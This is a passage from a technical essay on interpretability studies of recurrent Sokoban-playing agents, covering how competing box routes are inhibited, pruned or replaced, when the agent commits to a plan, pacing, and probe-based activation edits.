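| Step 0, tick 1 | 2nd | both routes visible, with "down" and "right" about equally strong on the box's square |
| Step 0, tick 2 to step 1, tick 1 | 3rd to 5th | extension continues along the routes |
| Step 1, tick 2 | 6th | one direction, "down", remains on the box's square |
| Step 2, tick 1 | 8th | extension ends |

The team attributes the early appearance of both routes to the encoder, and the geometry makes this plausible. Suppose the target lies four squares below the box and four to its right. Together, the two routes form the four sides of a larger square. The encoder's marks ahead of the box and behind the target lie on all four sides, so much of both routes can be in place before the extension kernels act. The kernels then fill in the gaps and corners.

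The routes differ in direction only on the box's own square. After that they use different squares and don't interfere with each other. When "right" loses on the box's square, the rest of that route presumably fades because it no longer gets support from the box's end. This would explain why the stronger route's takeover lasts through the second and third steps, although the box's square settles in a single tick.

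By the second tick, the losing route already included its bend, and it coexisted with the winner for about four ticks, or 12 convolutions. This fits the hold-and-prune account better than an early commitment to one route, but the box's square settled two ticks before extension ended, so the network may have chosen before either route was complete.

The agent picks a move after every third tick, so it made its first move while both routes were active. The competition between them ended just in time for its second move.

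### How the stronger direction silences the weaker

The team traced the outcome to the weights between the short-term box-movement channels. On average, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the other directions on the same square, which the team calls a winner-takes-all mechanism. The weakening works partly through gate *j*, as it does when one push holds back a later one on the same square. A strong negative input keeps *j* close to zero, so the network stops rewriting the weaker direction and it fades.

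A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Let *x* be the strength of "down" on the box's square and *y* the strength of "right". At each update, both change at once:

$$x' = 1.2x - 0.5y, \qquad y' = 1.2y - 0.5x$$

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The 1.2 stands for self-reinforcement and the 0.5 for inhibition. The table starts from 0.50 and 0.45, first with inhibition and then without it.

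| Update | *x*, with inhibition | *y*, with inhibition | *x*, without | *y*, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the inhibition, the weaker direction is silent after four updates, and the stronger one then grows to 1. Without it, both reach 1 and stay there.

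The reason is easier to see in the difference and the sum of the two strengths. Until one of them reaches 0 or 1,

$$x' - y' = 1.7\,(x - y), \qquad x' + y' = 0.7\,(x + y)$$

Each update widens the gap between the two directions by 70% and shrinks their total by 30%. The weaker direction reaches zero once the gap is as large as the total. A small lead is therefore enough to win, but it takes longer. Starting values of 0.50 and 0.49 take six updates to produce a winner, while 0.50 and 0.20 take one.

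The team designed the level with two equal routes so that the two directions would start almost equal, which is when competing routes coexist longest, so findings from it may not generalise to other levels. Where one direction has a clear early lead, the same mechanism could remove the other within a tick, which would look like an early commitment to one route.

If both directions in the example start at exactly 0.50, neither wins and both fade towards zero. In the trained network, "down" reinforces itself more strongly than "right" does, and the team says this difference breaks ties. In the example, raising *x*'s factor from 1.2 to 1.25 makes *x* win from an exact tie in five updates.

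Other information has only a limited time to change the result. If something further along the weaker route adds 0.2 to *y* after the second update, *y* leads by 0.36 to 0.31 and goes on to win. If the same 0.2 arrives after the fourth update, *y* has only 0.20 against 0.32 and still loses. In the real level, a signal from up to 12 squares away could reach the box's square during the four ticks when both routes coexist, which would cover most routes on an 8×8 board. The network could therefore take into account what lies along each route, but only if the kernels carry that information back before the contest ends.

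### What happens without the inhibition

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero. The network could no longer suppress the right-then-down route, and both routes remained active.

This is good evidence that the inhibition removes the losing route on this level. The route would not have faded anyway for lack of support, because the encoder and the extension kernels sustained it as long as nothing acted against it. However, the experiment covers only one level and one pair of directions, and it doesn't show how often the inhibition has to remove one of several well-developed routes in ordinary play.

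### When the inhibition appears in training

The team also examined copies of the network saved during training. In each copy, they averaged the weights that connect a direction's short-term box channels to themselves (*self*) and the weights that connect them to other directions (*cross*). They then computed

$$\text{WTA}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\textit{self} - \textit{cross}}{|\textit{self}| + |\textit{cross}|}$$

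The score is +1 when directions strengthen themselves and inhibit each other, and −1 when they do the opposite. For the first 10 million steps, both averages stayed near zero and the score was about −1. The score then rose quickly and reached +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the 2 billion training steps.

The score depends on the signs of the weights and is a poor measure of their size. If *self* is 0.01 and *cross* is −0.01, the score is +1. So the pattern was in place at 19 million steps, but the inhibition may still have been weak. The weights kept growing for the rest of training, until self-reinforcement reached about 0.5 and inhibition about 0.2 in size.

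Most of the benefit from extra thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, after the inhibition had taken shape. That order would make sense if the extra steps help only once the network can settle on one direction per square. But many other parts of the network were changing in the same period, so the order alone can't show that the inhibition made the extra steps useful.

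The agent that Bush and colleagues studied trained for less time than the other agent, but still more than ten times as long as the other agent took to develop the inhibition. If the two learned at a similar pace, the shorter training is unlikely to have prevented such a mechanism from forming.

### What gives one route the lead

The inhibition amplifies any existing lead, so the outcome depends on where the lead comes from. In the level with two equal routes, it came from a fixed difference in the weights. "Down" beat "right" because its self-reinforcement is stronger, which would be true wherever the target was. This does no harm when the routes are equally long, but it doesn't involve comparing them.

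The routes usually differ in length, and the network tends to find the shortest. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this was a side effect of how routes grow. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one normally reaches the target first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then strengthens it and deletes the alternatives. If they are right, the network selects for an early connection, which a short route tends to make.

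To separate length from timing, the team built a level with a 13-square route on the left and a 7-square route on the right. They wrote both into the network's starting state, each with its last two squares missing, and let the network run. Both routes reached the target, and the network then kept the longer one and removed the shorter one. When the team left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, the shorter one won.

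| | Both routes two squares short | Longer route three squares short, shorter route two |
|---|---|---|
| If the shorter route always won | shorter wins | shorter wins |
| If the first to connect always won | tie | shorter wins |
| What happened | longer wins | shorter wins |

The network therefore doesn't always pick the shorter of two routes. A rule that the first route to connect wins fits the second test but doesn't settle the first test, where both routes had the same distance left to cover. The team thinks the longer route won that test because it arrived with higher activation through the linear extension kernels, which are stronger than the turn kernels. A route almost twice as long can thus win if its last squares run straight and the shorter route bends near the end.

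The longer route's six extra pushes would have lost the agent 0.6 points in step penalties. Training also discounted future rewards by 3% per step, so a reward delayed by six steps is worth about 17% less (1 − 0.97⁶).

The researchers placed both routes in the network by hand, which skipped the early ticks when directions normally compete on the box's square. The test therefore shows that the network can carry two long rival routes through to the target and then drop one, but not whether it would reach that state by itself. For that to happen, a 13-square route would normally have to survive beside a 7-square one until it was almost finished. A third version, with one square missing from the longer route and three from the shorter, would test the timing rule more directly because the longer route would have a clear head start.

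Bush and colleagues tried to make their agent push a box along a long route instead of a short one. They built levels in which three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can take either route. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short one. To the activations on squares along the short route, the researchers added the probe's pattern for "no box will leave this square", meaning the weights that the probe had learned for that answer. At the same time, they added the pattern for the direction that starts the long route on the box's square. With these edits, the agent solved the level by the long route in 56.2% of cases when they were applied to the bottom layer, 72.7% in the middle layer and 80.6% in the top layer. With random patterns instead, it did so in 31.5%, 30.9% and 4.1% of cases.

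The top-layer result is the clearest because random edits almost never worked there. It shows that weakening one route and supporting another can reverse the agent's usual choice, as one would expect if a similar contest took place in this agent. It does not show that the long route was present before the edit, because the edit supplied that route's first direction.

Some influences on the lead remain unexplained. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, extension tends towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, if they are no more than 10 to 15 squares apart. Many possible rivals may therefore never start to grow. The choice of route also changed when the team slightly altered the shape of an obstacle or moved the player by one square, in ways unrelated to which route was best. One channel might be involved, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for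 these changes. According to the team's informal notes, it marks lines from boxes to targets that "light up when agent comes close to the box".

The player's own path shows a similar sensitivity. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a single box next to its target and two equally good ways for the player to walk there. The agent took three steps to the right, returned to the start and went left. When the researchers used a probe to favour either path on the first step, the agent followed that path to the end, as one would expect if mutual inhibition amplifies small leads. Without the probe, the agent may have changed its mind between the two paths, or it may have been pacing to gain time.

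A route that leads early can still lose. In a nearly empty level, the researchers used the box-direction probe to steer a box along a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed this route until the edits stopped, then computed a simpler one and switched to it. The edits had let the roundabout route determine the next push, but had not given it enough support along its length to persist without them.

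### Two failed searches for a comparison of values

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network scores its plans. They trained linear probes to predict the output of the critic, the part of the network that estimates the reward still to come. A probe that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output, depending on the layer. A probe that read one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers checked whether the square-by-square predictions showed the values of different plans and found no such pattern.

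A probe that read only the activations averaged over the board did almost as well as the whole-board probe, at 95.2% to 99.5%. The team attributes this to both probes counting the squares the player will step on. With four boxes and a fixed reward for each, most of the variation between positions that the agent will solve comes from the number of steps left, so counting squares gives a good estimate.

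This result is weaker evidence against a comparison than it may seem. The critic produces one number for the whole position, even while two rival routes are active, so a probe trained on that number is not trained to find the value of each route. The probe could fail to find separate values because the network has none, or because the network compares routes by some quantity other than expected reward. The later work suggests one such quantity, the strength of the marks.

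The other attempt compared the network with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore next and always expands the one with the lowest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where *g(n)* is the number of moves made to reach position *n* and *h(n)* is an estimate of the number still needed. For *h*, the team added up each box's distance to its nearest target, counting squares across and down and ignoring walls. The number of positions that A\* expands is a measure of how much searching a level requires. If the network searched in a similar way, levels that need more expansions should also need more thinking steps.

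They found little relation between the two, and at most a weak correlation among the levels with the largest searches. But levels that the agent solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

The comparison is better evidence about how the network searches than about whether it searches. A\* explores positions of the whole board. If four boxes could each stand on any of ten squares, there would be up to 10,000 arrangements. The network represents each box's route separately and extends all the routes at once, so the time it needs should depend more on their length than on the number of combinations. Its need for extra time on levels with long solutions and the lack of correlation both fit this. The team said the network might search with a different heuristic (a rule of thumb for what to explore next).

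### Does the strength of a route count as its value?

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues proposed that the path channels already contained the network's value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a position, or from taking a given action there. Path channels have a similar form, with a number for each square and direction. The team argues that they also act as a value function, since the strength of the marks determines which direction survives on a square and when the network abandons a route.

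The extension kernels carry positive and negative values along a route in both directions, so an obstacle several squares away can weaken the mark on the box's square. No single part of the network stores the value of a whole route. According to the team, that value emerges when these influences reach a balance.

But the strengths don't track reward as a value function should. The agent's reward falls with every step, so a 7-square route should be worth more than a 13-square one, yet the longer route won when its marks were stronger. The researchers acknowledge this and state that the path channels don't capture a plan's length at all. They consider the mismatch benign because short routes usually win anyway. The tie-breaker also ignores reward, since the weights alone give "down" an advantage over "right".

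The level with two equal routes is relevant to the team's 2024 definition of search, which requires generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. Two routes for the same box were active for about four ticks, so the network does generate several plans. The 2024 paper had reported no evidence of this, so the later result replaces the earlier one on this point. Whether the network also evaluates the plans and chooses the best depends on what "value" means. If it means whichever number decides the contest, the winner has the highest value by definition, so any winner meets the requirement to choose the best. If it means an estimate of how well a route will turn out, the strengths count as values only to the extent that they track outcomes.

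A route's strength seems to partly reflect its quality. A route that runs into a wall loses strength, and a route that reaches the target gains an advantage over one that doesn't. But among routes that reach the target, strength seems to depend on how straight the last squares are and which direction the weights favour, and neither makes a route better. On this reading, the network distinguishes routes that work from routes that don't, but has no reliable way to rank those that work.

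That may be enough for search in a broader sense. Breadth-first search extends all routes one square at a time and takes the first that arrives. It never scores routes, because the first to arrive is also the shortest. The competition between routes in the network is more like this than like A\*, except that stronger marks can override the order of arrival. Someone who counts breadth-first search as search has little reason to exclude what happens on the level with two equal routes, though someone who requires an explicit evaluation of outcomes can still doubt that it is search.

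Bush and colleagues also require evaluation, which they infer because infeasible routes disappear from the probe's pictures. A network that only checked whether routes were feasible would meet that standard, even if it never ranked two feasible routes.

The 2025 paper's larger claim, that the network is a mesa-optimizer, depends on the stricter reading. A mesa-optimizer is a network that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning, and the paper cites the network's planning process and learned value function as evidence. The evidence for a planning process is stronger than the evidence that the value function represents the agent's goal. A direct test would take many ordinary levels, measure the strengths of two rival routes just before the inhibition removes one, and check whether the stronger route would also have earned more reward.

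## How a blocked or conflicting route is dropped

A route can also disappear because it leads nowhere. The network then has to erase marks it has already made and end up with another route. If both routes were active when the first failed, the network was pruning, as in the level with two equal routes. If the second route grew only afterwards, the network replaced the first.

Pruning is quick because both routes already exist, and the network only has to resolve the square where they diverge. Replacement takes longer because the network has to erase the old marks and then build the new route. Many cases fall in between, because a second route can exist as a single suppressed square or as a segment attached to a target that no box has reached. For each case below, I therefore ask how much of the second route existed when the network began to drop the first.

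### A dead end on a 20×20 level

The best-understood case is the junction level described earlier, where marks growing back from the target can continue up or turn left. Marks on the upward branch go in a "down" channel and marks on the leftward branch go in a "right" channel, because a box would travel along each branch in the opposite direction, towards the target. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the extension kernels activate both directions at the junction, but "down" is much stronger and suppresses "right".

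The route grows upwards from the junction until it meets a wall, then turns and continues leftwards in a "right" channel until it meets a second wall. Gate *o* is strongly negative on wall squares, so the channel takes a large negative value there. This stretch grew leftwards through the backward kernel, so the forward kernel spreads the negative value back to the right, along the squares the route has just covered. The erasure eventually weakens "down" at the junction, which lets "right" become active. The new branch then grows until it meets the marks coming from the box.

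A made-up rule shows how a negative value can travel. Suppose a route covers three squares, A, B and C, and C is next to the wall. At each update, a square's new strength is

$$p'(s) = 0.6\,p(s) + 0.5\,p(s_{\text{next}})$$

where $s_{\text{next}}$ is the neighbour on the side of the wall. Results above 1 become 1, and results below −1 become −1. The three squares start at 1, and the wall square stays at −1.

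| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.65 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.17 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −0.28 | −0.96 |
| 5 | 0.24 | −0.65 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.18 | −0.89 | −1 |

The square nearest the wall turns negative after two updates, the next after four and the last after six. If the wall square had a value of +1 instead, all three would stay at 1. If it had a value of 0, they would fade towards zero more slowly and never turn negative.

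The team tested the mechanism by replacing the negative values on the wall squares near the dead end with their absolute values. Instead of retreating, the route continued its "right" marks through the wall, and the network tried to join the two ends along an impossible path.

This is good evidence that the values at the wall control the retreat. However, the edit both removed the negative signal and put a strong positive mark on the wall, which the kernels could extend like any other mark. Setting the values there to zero would separate the two effects and show whether the network has to actively erase a failed route or whether the route fades once nothing supports its far end.

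The level is mostly a case of replacement. The turn kernel gives "right" some activation at the junction from the start, so the first square of the second branch was probably present but suppressed. The paper describes the rest of that branch as growing after the retreat and doesn't say how far it extended before then. The network also didn't need to store the branch, because the marks leading up to the junction keep activating "right" there through the turn kernel. The branch can therefore start again as soon as "down" weakens.

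The timing is known only roughly. The route's two ends were growing by the fourth tick, and the "right" channel had reached the dead end by the seventeenth. The next picture, labelled T28, shows the finished route. If the label means step 28, the last two pictures are about 23 steps apart, and the retreat and new growth could have happened at any time in between.

Whether a network can drop a route also depends on the size of its weights. On the 40×40 level, the network with weights scaled by 1.4 got stuck on a looping route that it could not erase. The same kernels build and erase routes, so strengthening them may help building more than erasing.

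### The same edit on ordinary levels

The junction level is a single example that Taufeeque and colleagues designed. To test whether the mechanism is more general, they searched 512 levels for moments when a mark lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had a negative value in the same channel. They then made the negative value positive and counted a success if the mark no longer weakened.

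The edit succeeded in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels (±5.0 points) and 48.9% in the short-term channels (±3.3). The researchers attribute the gap to the different uses of negative values in the two sets of channels. The long-term channels represent pushes that are not due soon, and the network removes these by passing negative values along the route. In the short-term channels, negative values are also used in the winner-takes-all competition and in rules of thumb that prevent deadlocks, which are positions from which the agent can no longer solve the level. The researchers expect that filtering out those cases would raise the short-term figure, but they did not filter them out.

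Completed pushes may be another reason, because the new picture of the board deletes the short-term mark of a finished push whatever value a neighbouring square has. The paper does not mention excluding these moments from the test, and they would affect the short-term channels most.

If the margins of error are ordinary 95% intervals for a proportion, the figures cover about 195 cases in the long-term channels and about 880 in the short-term ones. On that estimate, the edit succeeded in only about 55% of all cases, and most of the sudden losses were in the short-term channels, where the explanation works less well.

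The test is more informative about how routes shrink than about what replaces them. It measured one mark over one step, so it doesn't show whether another route for the same box was active. Some of the failures in the short-term channels could be pruning, where a stronger direction suppresses a weaker one, but the paper doesn't report how many. The 85.1% applies only to marks with a negative neighbour, so it isn't the share of all lost routes that the mechanism explains.

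### Routes that the player cannot carry out

Bush and colleagues show five levels in which the decoded route for a box changes from a short route to a longer one. One is the corridor level described earlier, where the box would cut the player off from another box. In the other four, the player can't make one of the pushes that the short route needs. For example, one short route sends a box up through a corridor, but the player can't get below the box at the entrance. The decoded route then changes to a longer one that avoids the corridor. In another, the new route goes through a corridor further away.

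Unlike in the dead end, the squares along each short route are free in these cases, so the box could pass if something other than the player pushed it. A negative value at a wall is therefore unlikely to start the retreat. The other agent's rules against deadlocks might start it, since they also use negative values, but the paper on that agent does not describe how they work. Neither paper traces what erases a route that only the player's position rules out.

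Two of the five levels have a picture for every tick. One is the corridor level. In the other, the short route is visible after the first tick, and the network is already dropping it by the second. The captions mention only one route at a time for each box, which fits replacement better than pruning.

A second route could still be missing from the pictures. For each square, the probe scores five answers (four directions and "never"), and the picture shows only the answer with the highest score. If a second route's marks are too weak to beat "never", its squares stay blank, even where the two routes don't overlap. Publishing the scores for every tick would show whether the longer route was already gaining strength while the short one was still visible.

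The other three levels have only one picture per step. An overlap as long as the one in the level with two equal routes would still include at least one picture, so a strong second route should have been visible.

The evidence is weaker still for one box in the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues examined in 2024. The probe first predicted that the box would go down and then right, but the predicted route later changed. The box was the last of the four to reach a target, so the network had longer to revise its route than for any other box. The published picture combines predictions from the whole episode, with stronger colours for those that appeared more often, so it shows which routes the probe predicted but not when. The order comes only from the text. The new route could have been present all along or have grown later. Taufeeque and colleagues also don't say why the first route failed,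 so another box may have taken the target.

### Two boxes and one target

When two boxes have routes to the same target, one route has to change. Bush and colleagues show five such levels, including the one described earlier in which the lower-left box switches to a target at the top. In another, two boxes have routes to the lower-right target after the third tick, but the lowest box can reach only that target. At the fourth tick, the other box's route leads elsewhere.

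That change took a single tick. The second route may already have existed, or a short route could have formed within that tick, since marks can advance up to three squares per tick from each end. The caption does not give the length of the new route.

In another level, the lower-left box at first has a route towards the lower-right targets. According to Bush and colleagues, the agent then connects this box to a route it had already built from the top-left target. This is their paper's clearest case of a replacement route that partly existed beforehand.

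It also suggests why reassigning a box might be easier than finding a detour. Routes grow back from every target, including those no box is heading to. If two boxes have routes to the same target, and there are as many targets as boxes, at least one target has no box heading to it. Part of a route from that target can already exist when one of the two boxes needs a new destination. This part is not yet a rival route, because it isn't connected to the box, but the network doesn't have to build the new route from scratch.

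The agents don't always resolve the conflict. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target until it runs out of time. They call this a trivial failure for an agent that otherwise plans well. So a network can have routes for both boxes and still not detect that they conflict.

An editing experiment by Bush and colleagues hints at where in the network a clash takes effect. They used 200 levels that were like those in the corridor test and that the agent did not solve without extra thinking steps. In one version, they added the probe's pattern for "the player will step onto this square" at the corridor's entrance. In another, they added the pattern for pushing the near box out of the way.

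In the middle layer, the first edit was highly successful, while the second did no better than random patterns. In the top layer, editing the box's direction worked much better than editing the player's path. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts in the middle layer or between the middle and top layers, and that the top layer updates the box routes without detecting conflicts itself.

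The edit to the player's path did not indicate where the near box should go instead, but the agent still found a push that left the corridor open. That push might already have been weakly marked, because it needs only one mark, on the box's own square. In the other agent, the encoder marks several directions out of a box from the first tick. The first push in a new direction is therefore the part of a second route most likely to exist in advance, but a probe that reports only one direction would miss it.

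### Walls that appear

In the examples so far, the researchers could not choose when a route failed. Bush and colleagues controlled this in another five levels by adding a wall on a box's planned route after the first step. In all five, the decoded route changed over the following steps to avoid the new wall. In one level, a box's route to its target changed from straight down to left, down and then right. In another, the new route went right, down, left and then up.

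The dead end on the 20×20 level suggests a likely mechanism. The network receives the encoded board at every tick, so a new wall affects the gates immediately. If this agent also gives walls negative values, its kernels would carry those values along the route towards both the box and the target. This explanation is based on the other agent, because the researchers did not examine this agent's kernels.

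This design is well suited to separating the two possibilities because the first route stays usable until the wall appears, so any earlier marks on the detour must belong to a second route. According to the captions, the detour forms after the wall appears, which suggests replacement. But a weak earlier detour could have gone unseen in these pictures too.

### Walls that disappear

In five further levels, Bush and colleagues instead removed a wall, which opened a better route for a box that already had a usable one.

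| Box | Wall removed after | Old route | Better route | Did the plan change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | step 1 | up, right, down | right | yes |
| Left | step 3 | right, up, left, down | left, up | no |
| Right | step 2 | left, up, right | right, up | yes |
| Right (another level) | step 2 | up and around a wall | shorter way past the gap | no |
| Centre | step 1 | around a wall | down | yes |

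The complete better route could not have been usable until the wall was removed. The network might already have built parts of it near the box or the target, but it had to finish the route afterwards. In the three levels where the plan changed, nothing blocked the old route either, so no obstacle could have erased it. Either the new route grew alongside the old one and then outcompeted it, or something removed the old route, which still worked, before the new one was ready.

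The first possibility seems more likely because it needs only mechanisms that the other agent has. In that case, the network built the second route late in these levels and then had to prune the first. One picture per step is too coarse to confirm that the two processes overlap.

Bush and colleagues conjecture that the agent may treat some routes as complete and in need of no further search, which could explain the two unchanged plans. Inhibition could produce the same result without a separate signal for completeness. By the time the wall is removed, the old direction may be strong enough on the box's square to suppress the new one before the new route has any support from the target.

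Both explanations predict that removing the wall later should be less likely to change the plan, and the results from the five levels loosely fit this. The plan changed in both levels where the wall was removed after the first step, in one of the two where it was removed after the second, and not in the one where it was removed after the third. The levels also differ in layout and in the layer the researchers decoded, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

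## When the agent commits to a route

An agent can commit to a route in two senses. Its network can settle on one route, so that the route's marks persist while those of any competing routes fade. Or its player can make a push that rules out the other routes, and only this kind of commitment can make the level unsolvable.

The evidence on timing seems to conflict, but much of the conflict goes away when the first five steps of an episode are treated separately from the rest. A probe can predict most pushes from the activations 50 steps before they happen, which suggests early commitment. Yet the agent solves more levels when it has to wait before moving, and it often walks in a circle before it touches a box.

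### Pushes predicted 50 steps ahead

Taufeeque and colleagues ran their agent on Boxoban's hard levels and measured how far in advance the box-direction probe predicts a push correctly. For pushes 50 steps away, the probe was correct at least 90% of the time. If the agent chose its routes only at the last moment, its pushes would be much harder to predict.

The data leave out the first five steps of every episode, so a push predicted 50 steps ahead comes at around step 55 or later. Many episodes are over by then, since the median solution of the unfiltered training levels takes 30 steps. The 90% figure therefore describes long episodes, and probably the last boxes in them. By the first step in the data, the network has already run for 18 ticks, three times as many as it needed to choose between the two equal routes in the level described earlier.

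The figure also counts only pushes that the agent went on to make, so it would not fall if the probe marked a rival route on other squares. The probe's F1 score, which does penalise wrong marks, is 86.4% over all distances. That score is consistent with some rival routes, but not with many that are strong enough for the probe to detect.

So the routes in this agent are mostly settled by about the sixth step. Before that, the evidence points the other way.

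### What six thinking steps change

The agent solves 4.7% more of the medium levels if it first spends six thinking steps on the opening position. Taufeeque and colleagues later attached the same 4.7% to ten repeats of the opening picture, but the detailed results from 2024 fit six:

| Result with six thinking steps, compared with none | Share of levels |
|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking steps | 6.87% |
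| Solved only without them | 2.23% |
| Solved both ways, higher reward with them | 18.98% |
| Solved both ways, same reward | 50.16% |
| Solved both ways, lower reward with them | 5.26% |
| Not solved either way | 16.50% |

With the thinking steps, the solve rate rises from 76.6% to 81.3%. The agent solves 29% of the levels that it would otherwise have failed and fails 3% of those that it would otherwise have solved. In half of all levels the reward stays exactly the same, which suggests that the 18 extra ticks did not change the plan, or at least not in a way that mattered.

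In the rescued levels, the agent acts too soon without thinking steps, pushing the first box onto a target about four steps too early. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that with thinking steps, the agent takes longer to place the first three boxes in these levels but less time to place the fourth. In one example, the agent without thinking steps starts by pushing a box one square to the right. When it then pushes a second box to its target, it blocks the way for a third. With thinking steps, it pushes the second box first, which leaves room for all the others.

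All of this can happen even when each box has a good route. A route on an 8×8 board can form within a step or two, but the benefit of extra time keeps growing up to six steps, so that time probably goes into working out the relations between routes, such as which box has to move first. This fits the corridor test described earlier, where the agent's planned push changed only after a path had grown back from a distant box.

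The most extreme case is the set of 200 corridor levels that Bush and colleagues used for their editing experiment. Their agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps and the vast majority with them. It always starts one square away from the box that it must not push onto the near target, so it has almost no time to plan while walking. A single edit in the right layer could replace the thinking steps, so the agent was missing one or two marks when it pushed the box.

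To see when this benefit appears in training, the same team saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps, up to 50 million, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them. The probes could read future moves most accurately from the copies that gained the most. This is consistent with the agent spending the extra time on the routes that the probes read, although many other skills improve over the same period.

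More thinking steps don't always help. In the agent that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, the benefit levels off after six steps and shrinks slightly beyond 16. In one medium level, thinking steps make the agent begin with a different box and then double back for the others, which takes longer. The team also tried levels from public Sokoban collections, some of them on boards larger than the training levels. The agent solved one such level with anything from 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. Another level took 128 thinking steps to solve. A network that settled on a plan and kept it should still solve with 32 steps a level it solved with 16, so at least on unfamiliar levels, the plan can keep changing long after a usable one has appeared.

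### Pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues' agent loses 0.1 points for each step it paces, and pacing leaves the boxes where they were, so training should remove the habit unless it brings some benefit. The team argues that pacing gives the agent time to plan before an irreversible push.

They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones. Most began within the first five steps of the episode. On hard levels, the plan decoded at the start of a cycle had an F1 score of 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at the same point in episodes where the agent was not pacing. The agent therefore tends to pace when its plan is poor.

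The plan also improves faster during cycles than outside them. On medium levels it gains 1.40 points per step during cycles and 0.84 outside them. The team counts this as evidence that pacing serves planning, but a poor plan has more room to improve. On hard levels, the plan is 48.9 points short of a perfect score at the start of a cycle, so a gain of 0.96 points per step closes about 2.0% of the gap. Outside cycles it is 31.9 points short, and a gain of 0.60 closes about 1.9%. The network seems to plan at its usual rate while the agent paces, and the agent benefits because no box moves in the meantime.

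Better evidence comes from giving the agent time in some other way:

- After six thinking steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappear.
- The team caught the agent just before a cycle of *N* steps and gave it *N* thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque and colleagues report that 82.39% of cycles vanished under this treatment.
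- They trained new agents for 800 million steps with a "stand still" move that cost 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 points, while walking still cost 0.1. The cheaper it was to stand still, the more often the agents did so. The total number of steps spent in cycles, counting the ones spent standing still, stayed about the same or fell slightly.

The retraining result is hard to explain if the cycles are accidental, because the agent would then have no reason to replace walking with waiting. The result is less clear-cut than it looks, though, because the new agents' solve rates ranged from about 70% down to 60%. The researchers call these rates similar, but the difference is twice the gain from six thinking steps. They also accept that a small share of the cycles are probably accidental.

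The agent's pacing shows that it can delay a push when its plan is unfinished. It does so unreliably, since giving it extra thinking steps lets it solve some levels it would otherwise fail. What triggers the delay is unclear. A probe trained to detect whether the agent is in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering "yes", which the team took as a sign that the network does not represent its own pacing. But they trained the probe without the first five steps of each episode, when most cycles begin.

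The delay might not need a separate trigger. If no push has enough support yet, the player's next move could come from whichever weak path is strongest at that step, and that path could change from one step to the next. In the level with two equally good walks to a single box, the agent went three steps one way and then turned back, which fits this explanation. The team did not test this idea on ordinary cycles.

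Pacing is compatible with both accounts of how routes form. The agent could be pacing until the network settles on one of two rival routes, or until it finishes building a single route.

### How an edit with a probe rewrites the plan

To find out how firmly the agent holds a route once it has one, researchers try to push it onto another. Both teams do this with the vectors that their probes have learned. The score that a linear probe gives an answer such as "right" or "never" is the product of the activations on the square, *g*, and a vector of weights for that answer, $w_k$. Bush and colleagues add the vector itself to the activations:

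$$g' = g + w_k, \qquad w_k \cdot g' = w_k \cdot g + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

The score for answer *k* goes up by the squared length of its vector, so the probe becomes more likely to predict "right" on that square. This is arithmetic and would happen in any network. The experiment tests whether the agent's own filters respond to the same pattern, because its behaviour changes only if they do.

Adding the same vector everywhere gives every square the same push, whatever the network had there before. Taufeeque and colleagues instead raise the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

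$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here *h* is the activations and *p* is the probe's vector. If the old score was below $\alpha$, substituting gives $h' \cdot p = \alpha$. Otherwise, the score doesn't change. The researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero.

Suppose the vector's squared length is 4 and $\alpha$ is 30, the value that worked best for the box-direction probe. If "right" has a score of 6 on some square, the simple method raises it to 10 and the adaptive one to 30. If the score is −20, because the network strongly favors another direction, the simple method raises it only to −16, and "right" probably still loses. The adaptive method still raises it to 30. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed the adaptive method to see any effect on the hard levels. Very large values of $\alpha$ made the agent act at random.

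### Levels with a short way and a long way

Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels. In the Box-Shortcut levels, described earlier, a box can take a short or a long route. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the player can walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In both sets, the edits mark the short way "never" and add the first direction of the long way.

| Layer edited | Box takes the long route | With random vectors | Player takes the long path | With random vectors |
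|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 56.2% | 31.5% (±13.9) | 94.6% | 33.7% (±32.7) |
| Middle | 72.7% | 30.9% (±25.8) | 90.1% | 29.8% (±36.8) |
| Top | 80.6% | 4.1% (±5.4) | 98.8% | 27.8% (±37.9) |

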